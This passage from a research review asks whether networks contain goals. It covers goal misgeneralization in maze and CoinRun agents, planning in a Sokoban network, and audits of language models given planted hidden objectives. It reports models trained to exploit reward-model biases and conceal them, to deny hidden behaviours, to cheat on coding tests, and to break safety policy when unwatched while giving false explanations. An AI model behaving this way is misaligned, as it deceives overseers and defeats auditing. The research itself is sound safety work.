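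A further check is to see where ordinary activations lie before any intervention. The researchers mapped which output each point in the two dimensions produced. For a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, activations from singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those from plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasitic features, the two groups were neatly separated, but along a line unrelated to the output, and the intervention had to move them elsewhere to change the output.

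### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another reply is to allow every map but prefer simple ones. Some evidence supports this, since the complexity a map needed to fit Pythia perfectly fell during training. An algorithm that fits a trained network through a simple map, but an untrained one only through a complicated map, has probably captured something the network learned in training. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and researchers who use probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it. The map that found the dubious carry variable was also simple, barely more complex than a rotation. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron.

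Other restrictions help somewhat. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate group of low-level parts, penalising maps that implicitly assume away a causal influence, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures mitigate the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.

The best reply is to require success on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that a network implements an algorithm relative to whatever class of maps one allows, but they argue that not every such claim is explanatory. People rarely want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They want to know what the system will do next, and a contrived map doesn't help with that. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by comparing two relations. If the child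 also knows up from down, they should be able to compare arrows too. If they can't, the original explanation overstated what they had learned. Similarly, when Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on sentences with names not used in training, its accuracy was low.

But new inputs help to separate competing descriptions only if those descriptions predict different results on them. The same maps had done well on unseen sentences that reused familiar names, and the parasitic features also passed on held-out test sets. More mazes with red walls and cheese on the right would never expose the false explanation based on wall colour. A single maze with red walls and cheese on the left would, because the mouse would turn left. To choose that maze, the researcher must already suspect that wall colour, rather than the cheese, could explain the mouse's turns. Testing on new inputs therefore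 works best for choosing between descriptions that somebody has already thought of, and the same is true of observing behaviour. Interventions add a great deal of evidence to behavioural observations, but researchers still have to imagine the alternatives.

### Treating explanations as equivalent

Perhaps researchers should stop looking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets them predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a more exact approach, counting two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They try to detect whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what it is.

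Their test makes variants of each network by altering parts that appear to play no role in the task. It then checks whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. With $s$ for the number of times the own variant is closer, over $n$ rounds that each check both networks, the score is

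$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the two networks work alike, a network's own variant is closer only half the time, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, built them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same procedure got high scores. The four procedures that sort the list scored 0.43 on average against each other and 0.01 against the two that count duplicates, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity. On the task about who received the object, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the two families,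 compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

This method looks useful for studying objectives. Somebody could train one mouse with cheese in every part of the maze and another with cheese only in the corner, then see which of them an unfamiliar mouse resembles, without having to say what form the goal takes inside any of them. But to make variants of a real model, the method needs a circuit that separates the parts that matter from those that don't, and Méloux and colleagues found dozens of candidates in their tiny exclusive-or network. The method also compares only how networks carry out one task on chosen inputs, so two mice that run a maze in the same way may still have different preferences that only an unusual maze would reveal.

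### Claims about what a network pursues

All 45,702 explanations of the small network in Méloux and colleagues' main example have it computing exclusive or, but they differ on how it does so. A claim about what a network pursues can likewise hold across different explanations of its mechanism. If every account of the mouse that passes the tests has it turning towards the cheese wherever the cheese is, then "it pursues the cheese" is well supported, however many ways there are to assign its neurons to variables. Non-uniqueness is therefore no reason to think that all descriptions are equally good. "It goes to the corner" fails once the cheese is moved out of the corner, and no way of mapping neurons to variables can fix a description that gets the ordinary behaviour wrong.

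Having more than one answer is a bigger problem for claims about an internal objective, because they concern how the network works. Comparing routes by a criterion and reacting to nearby walls are different algorithms, and two different algorithms can both get perfect scores on the same network. People who think of an objective as part of the network would expect the right restrictions to single out the right mechanism. They may be correct, but nobody has yet found restrictions that guarantee it. People who think of an objective as a pattern in behaviour can accept several mechanisms, but then they cannot rely on looking inside the network to learn which pattern will continue in settings nobody has tried.

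A failed test needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one. A search over rotations found no carry variable in Llama, but the model may still encode one in another form or at another site. Likewise, failing to find an objective with one class of maps at one layer is not enough to conclude that the network doesn't pursue it.

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating such claims and describe the field's standards as still evolving. Until researchers settle on a framework, readers can judge a claim that the mouse's network pursues cheese only if they know how it was tested. They would need to know which maps the researchers allowed, how often the mouse followed the swapped position when the swap was predicted to change its behavior, and how well the same maps did on an untrained network. They would also need the score for the description "it goes to the corner"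 in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

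## Whether agents in mazes, puzzles and grid worlds contain their goals

Small agents are a good place to look for an objective inside a network, because researchers can move the cheese in a maze, add a second object or redraw the walls. They also know the best move from every square, so when an agent fails, they can often tell whether it has the wrong goal or lacks skill.

### Keeping the skill and missing the target

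Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random spot, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them, so its raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, the trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

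A little variety in the coin's position during training can change what an agent learns to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, their agents pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

The preference for the corner of the maze was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the cheese placed at random in a larger region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted the reward.

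In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so "it looks for yellow things" was a better description than "it looks for lines".

A fourth agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned no points and collecting them took time. Its behaviour suggests that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

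These agents have two outputs. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps guide training. In CoinRun, neither learned to track the coin itself. The actor learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic learned to associate reward with a particular location. Only the actor controls the character, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

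### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Mini and Grietzer's colleagues included Alex Turner, whose shard theory suggests that the network would contain several partial drives. The network has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

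The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it should respond only to the number of steps, but this one also responded to how near the cheese looked, even with walls in the way.

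About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found eleven channels with high values at the cheese's position.

To test whether the network uses the eleven channels, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but other information in them also has a small effect. The 40% is hard to judge alone because moving the cheese often doesn't change the best move.

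They then set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the direct path from the start to the chosen square and averaged the agent's probability of making each move on it:

$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}$$

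This is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along a path, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all reachable squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. If every move on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would walk straight to the square about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Results varied widely between squares. The edit worked well for squares near the route to the top-right corner and worse for squares farther away.

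Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find. The eleven channels account for the agent's attraction to cheese but not its pull to the corner, which shows in its behaviour and in the limits of the edits.

Nor do the edits reach the preference itself, since they change only where the rest of the network takes the cheese to be.

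### Networks that do not seek the cheese

The cheese channels would be weaker evidence of a goal if every maze network had them. Another team therefore compared three networks of the same design: one that seeks cheese, one that runs to the top-right corner, and one with random weights. They trained probes on each layer's activations to locate the cheese. In the middle and later layers, the probes did better on the cheese-seeking network than on the other two.

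They did better than chance even on the random network. Its layers still pass on a scrambled version of the picture, and shortcut connections carry the output of earlier layers forward.

The team next added a red gem to the maze along with the cheese. In the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, probes located the cheese and the mouse well, but located the gem about as poorly as they did in the random network. Part of the difference may come from the picture itself, where probes also found the gem harder to locate than the cheese. But the mouse was even harder to locate in the picture, and probes still located it easily in the later layers.

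At first, the researchers treated probe scores as a rough measure of mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader pointed out the mistake. If $C$ is the cheese's position, $X$ is the picture and $H$ is the activations that the network computes from the picture, then

$$I(C;H)\le I(C;X)$$

No layer can have more mutual information with the cheese's position than the picture does, because everything in the layer comes from the picture. A probe measures usable information, which is whatever a model as simple as the probe can extract. The cheese-seeking network seems to convert the cheese's position into an easily extracted form and keep it in that form. The gem's position may still be present in a form that the probe can't read.

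This method could not find the corner-seeking network's goal, because probes could read the position of the top-right corner from every network, including the random one.

### Plans in Sokoban

An agent that reacts to nearby cheese may not need to plan, but Sokoban is hard to play without planning. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push against a wall can make the level impossible to finish.

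Researchers have mostly studied a network called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. It keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computation. It has no built-in search algorithm and isn't given the rules of the game.

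*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes read only the activations for that square and had just 160 parameters, but they did far better than probes that read the picture. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

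The arrows also changed while the network was running. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Some led into a dead end and then changed course. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each tick, as we would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long route. An agent controlled by its plan should then take the long route and still solve the level. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with the range across the three layers.

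| What the researchers rerouted | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walk | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| The route of a box | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used standard hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the predicted direction for a box, the agent's move changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without leading to an obvious dead end. Changing the predicted direction of the agent worked much less often (7.1% and 20.7% by the same measures), so the agent's moves depend more on its plan for the boxes than on its plan for its own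 movement.

When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed that. We would expect this from a system with a goal that outlasts any particular plan. But the researchers had edited only one square at a time, so the recovery could also have come from the parts of the old plan they had left alone.

The agent also often walked in a circle before it touched a box, even though it lost a tenth of a point for every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. When the researchers gave it six steps to wait at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles to give itself more time to plan.

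### How one plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. In a typical one, a high value at a square means "when a box is here, push it right". Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

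They then examined the kernels, small grids of weights that carry activations from a square to its neighbours, and found that they encode part of the rules of the game. When the agent pushes a box right, the box moves one square right, so a kernel extends a "push right" mark by one square in that direction. Other kernels extend marks in reverse, from the target towards the box.

Suppose that $R(x,y)$ is the strength of "push right" at a square and $D(x,y)$ is the strength of "push down", with $x$ counted to the right and $y$ counted downwards. A simplified version of one update, for a network with just these two channels, is

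$$R_{\text{new}}(x,y)=g\Big(s\,R(x,y)+w\,[R(x-1,y)+R(x+1,y)]+u\,[D(x,y-1)+D(x+1,y)]-v\,D(x,y)+e(x,y)\Big)$$

The function $g$ keeps the result within bounds. The term with $s$ lets a mark persist, and the terms with $w$ extend straight lines forwards and backwards. The terms with $u$ join a line to one in the other direction, and $u$ is smaller than $w$, so going straight gets more weight than turning. The term with $v$ makes the two directions compete for a square. The term $e$ comes from the picture and marks boxes, targets and walls. The update for $D$ has the same form.

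If a box is at $(0,0)$ and its target is at $(2,2)$, with no walls between them, the box can go down and then right, or right and then down.

1. The picture starts both routes at both ends. $D$ and $R$ become active at the box. $R(1,2)$ and $D(2,1)$ also become active, because a push from either of those squares would put the box on the target.
2. The straight kernels extend the lines. From the box, they activate $D(0,1)$ and $R(1,0)$. From the target, they work backwards and activate $R(0,2)$ and $D(2,0)$.
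3. The turn kernels join the pieces. A push down from $(0,1)$ puts the box at $(0,2)$, where "push right" is already active, so each mark strengthens the other. The same happens at the corner of the other route. Negative values at the target stop the lines from running past it.
4. The box can't go both ways, so $D(0,0)$ and $R(0,0)$ suppress each other. The weights slightly favour "down", which wins. The other route loses its support and fades.

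In the real level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, both routes appeared almost at once, and the network settled on "down" during its second step. In another level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers deleted the weights that make the directions compete.

The same kernels also let the network abandon a bad route. When a line runs into a wall, the wall adds a negative value, which travels back along the line and weakens it until another branch can take over. In one level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

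This account is much more detailed than any of the maze network, and the same kinds of channels and kernels appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately. It also led to a useful prediction about large boards, where the original network failed because its lines faded with distance. Strengthening the kernels let it solve some levels of up to 40 squares a side, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. But the account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

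### Whether anything scores the plans

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a value attached to each competing plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

Probes did find the critic's estimate of future reward. A probe on the whole board explained 97.7–99.7% of the estimate's variation, depending on the layer, and a probe that saw only averages over the board explained 95.2–99.5%. The averages are probably nearly enough because the network counts the squares it predicts the agent will step on. Each step lowers the reward by a fixed amount, so the length of the plan almost determines the reward. If that is right, the network computes the estimate from the plan and does not use it to choose the plan.

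In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the earlier one, went further and argued that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches using its own criterion. They also argued that the path channels contain the network's learned value function. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones, the kernels pass both along each route, and the network selects the strongest route.

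They also showed that this value function is odd, because it doesn't compare the lengths of routes. The training reward penalises every step, so a good value function should rank shorter routes higher. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because a shorter line takes fewer ticks to connect. To test this, the researchers gave it a head start on two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, leaving two squares missing from each. It took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one. Saying that the network "prefers short routes" therefore only describes which line usually connects first.

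The evidence that the network plans is strong. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is more debatable, because Hubinger and colleagues required the system to explicitly represent an objective function. In the path channels, a single number encodes both where the box will go and how strongly the network favours that move, so changing the number would change both the plan and its score.

The weights that start a line at every target are the closest thing to a lasting preference. Researchers could rewire those weights to start lines at another kind of square, then check whether the agent pushes its boxes there with the same skill. If it did, that would be good evidence that the network encodes the goal separately from the way to reach it. The edits to path channels can't provide that evidence, because they change only the route.

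### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on a grid written out as text. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in words before each move. Its goal came from the prompt, whereas the mouse's had to come from training.

The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model, unlike the mouse, had no tendency to favor one corner.

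The model did sometimes pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key, though these were only about 3% of all moves, and some would head towards the key by chance. In a third test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

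The researchers suggest that the model has learned, from text about games, that keys lead to progress, and that the instruction in the prompt doesn't fully suppress this association. The result is similar to the one for the maze agent that hoarded keys, although this model had never earned a reward for collecting keys on these grids.

To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained a small neural network as a probe to identify what was on each square. Before the model began to reason, the probe was about 70% accurate, and up to 75.7% accurate on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was only 39.1% accurate. The neural network's map was blurred, with several squares around the true goal marked as the goal, but its best guess was on average within two squares of the true goal, even on the largest grids. It located walls poorly.

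A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right. In most conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of what the model uses.

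After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to read. A second kind of probe, which predicted the next ten moves all at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning, though it got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to represent a rough version of the whole route at first, and then mainly the next step.

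These results reveal less of the mechanism than the work on Sokoban does. Single-layer swaps had no effect, so nobody has shown that the model acts on the activations that the probes read. The model had also just been given the goal's location, so it is unsurprising that its activations contain some trace of that location.

### Goals without a separate criterion

The maze and Sokoban networks encode targets or plans and use them to choose moves. This is evidence against the idea that a goal is only something an observer reads into behaviour. It also supports the argument that an agent must contain information about its target before reaching it. But none of these studies found a criterion that an investigator could separate from the targets and plans. The edits changed where the agent took the cheese to be, or which way it would push a box, but they did not make an agent that was skilled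 at reaching the cheese skilled at avoiding it instead.

The maze network gives some support to shard theory's view that training produces several drives. It has one tendency to move towards the cheese, which is stronger when the cheese looks near, and another to move towards the corner. It has no known part that weighs one against the other.

The Sokoban network better fits the view that an objective is a part of the network, because it compares routes and abandons bad ones. Its criterion for choosing between them, if it has one, is spread over the weights that start, extend and suppress routes. People who treat an objective as a pattern in behaviour can point out that "it puts the boxes on the targets" predicted nearly everything the agent did before anyone had found a path channel. Examining the network's internals revealed cases where that description is not enough, such as when a longer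 route wins because it has a head start.

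## Whether an objective planted in a language model can be read back

Researchers can test the objective of a maze-solving AI by moving the cheese, but they have no test that simple for a commercial language model. If they find a feature that looks like a goal, they can't confirm that the model has that goal, and if they find nothing, they may have missed it. Many researchers therefore plant an objective first, by training a model to pursue something unusual and conceal it. They then see whether people or tools without this information can discover the objective. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

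Researchers who plant an objective in a model know what they trained it on and can measure what it does, but they don't know what structure the training produced inside the network. A correct guess about the planted objective therefore matches the training and the behaviour, but separate evidence is needed to show that it also matches the internal structure.

### A model that exploits its scorer

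The best-known planted objective is to exploit the mistakes of a reward model, a network that developers train to score answers roughly as people would. Its scores then serve as the reward in later training. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue this objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and other researchers call the resulting model the reward-model sycophant.

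*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the training. The first stage used text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

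The remaining five biases served as a test, because a model that was trying to please reward models would have a reason to act on these five, while one that had only picked up 47 habits would not. One of the five was that reward models supposedly like poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training never rewarded the model for such verses, yet it wrote them more often as training on the other biases went on.

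*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model also became more likely to act on new biases that only its prompt described. This favours the description that the model tries to please reward models in general over the narrower one that it does whatever the Oxford study describes. Both descriptions would predict the previous result.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams then audited the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that access to the training data was crucial to these early successes. When other researchers later repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people, the agents succeeded if they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the autoencoder's training data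 left out the documents about the study. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a way to search for documents that revealed the objective.

### Where the planted goal acts

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the sycophant's goal affects its answers. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features, to stand in for part of the network's computation. For a given prompt, they could draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features promote or suppress one another and the next word. The graph describes the stand-in rather than the network, so they checked it by suppressing features in the real network.

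One feature was active almost only in passages about the invented study or its biases when the text was ordinary prose, but it was active nearly all the time in conversations. The researchers formatted each of 100 short questions and requests as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which touches on one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases followed a similar pattern, though one of them was active in only 19 of the dialogues. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had made the biases part of the Assistant character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also links a broad change in a model's conduct to a single persona feature.

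Suppressing these features weakened the behaviour. After a one-line poem, the probability that the model would begin a verse about the poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. When a user asked about top law schools, the model listed some and then, in 42 per cent of samples, told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. In another 56 per cent, it urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6 per cent and zero, respectively.

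When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "chocolate", but the features for reward-model biases contributed little to that answer. Features for herbs and other cooking topics had stronger, direct paths to the word "chocolate". The researchers had rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and this training seems to have created a direct link between cooking and chocolate alongside the general strategy of satisfying reward-model biases. Strongly suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the general strategy had some influence.

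The description "It tries to please reward models" therefore covers at least two mechanisms. The general strategy fits the character view, since it is active whenever the network portrays the Assistant. The chocolate habit looks more like one of shard theory's drives. If an objective is a part of the network, the features could be that part, but they may represent only the belief that reward models like certain things. Suppressing that belief would stop the behaviour even if the wish to please reward models was elsewhere in the network. This is Chalmers's distinction between a proposition and a system's attitude to it.

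The researchers also knew what to look for. They were satisfied with the attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the method doesn't show why the network attends to one part of a text rather than another.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They chose 14 behaviours to plant, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most are narrower than an objective, though a few come close, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which produced four models per behaviour.

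The researchers planted each behaviour by training Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it. The models play a fictional AI called PRISM-4, so each behaviour is by design a trait of that character. To discourage confessions, the researchers trained the model to imitate evasive answers, either with or without a penalty for confessing. Adding the penalty worked better.

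The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. This standard is generous, since an auditor could make nine false accusations and still succeed.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's text. In one, a second language model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside any conversation, and the agent read the results. This raised success to 58.0%. A similar tool that made the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and another that supplied the beginning of the model's reply reached 51.6%. Without the second model writing the inputs, none of the three tools did better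 than chat.

White-box tools, which use activations, helped less, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confessions | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | 6.7 points better |
| Demonstrations | Imitating evasive answers | Little change |
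| Documents | Also penalising confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Also penalising confessions | 3.8 points worse |

The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and penalized for confessing. Average success on them was 22.2% across tools, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The plain-text tool did best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 should tend to write more of them.

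Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Models steered with a vector computed from honest and dishonest answers often generated false reports of faults in themselves, and the agent spent effort following them up.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of the plain-text tool, the agent never used it. At other times, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one set of models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool worked well when the agent only needed to find a topic. The agent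 detected one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

A stronger agent might close some of this gap, so a failed audit in this benchmark is weak evidence that the network contains nothing to find.

### Finding what a decision depends on

Black-box tools have an unfair advantage if a model will describe its own behaviour under mild pressure. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by controlling what models say about themselves. They fine-tuned 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a situation and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might depend only on how closely anyone is watching, whether logging is on and how risky the request is. The researchers trained some models to explain their true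 rule, some to give a false one that cited other facts, and some to explain nothing.

They then gave an auditor ten of the model's decisions plus, in some conditions, the output of a tool, and asked it to predict further decisions. A short theorem limits how much any tool can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best achievable accuracy, $D$ is the ten decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, $X$ is the new case and $Y$ is the model's decision on it. The term $I$ is the information the tool adds about that decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, $I$ is close to zero and even a perfect tool is redundant.

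| What the researchers trained the model to explain | Ten decisions only | Plus the model's explanation | Plus the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The best white-box tool, relevance patching, belongs to a family of methods based on gradients. The simplest of them measures how much a small change in each fact would affect the decision. If $\Delta$ is the network's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at the input, the importance of fact $f$ is

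$$s_f=\sum_{t\in f}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert$$

Other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the logit lens, gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens converts activations in the middle of the network directly into word predictions. Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that several of the tools assigned to each fact. For relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, belonging to the rule added about 2%, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model was reading about, rather than what its answer depended on, which the gradients did pick up.

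A network has to represent a car's colour to read about it, even if the colour doesn't affect its recommendation, so the difference between representational and causal correspondence matters in practice. But even relevance patching added less than seven points, and every method was close to guessing on rules that combined four facts.

### Turning activations into sentences

Most white-box tools produce features or scores that somebody must then interpret. They "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to describe activations in ordinary language instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study, and it works as follows:

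1. The model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations $h$ at one layer and one token.
2. The first network, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a word and writes a short passage $z$ about it.
3. The second network, the reconstructor, sees only the passage and tries to work out the original activations. Its answer is $\hat h$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a small error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller still.

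The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not reward the verbalizer for writing accurate or even readable sentences, so the two networks could have developed a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of text, and they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary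 meaning of the words.

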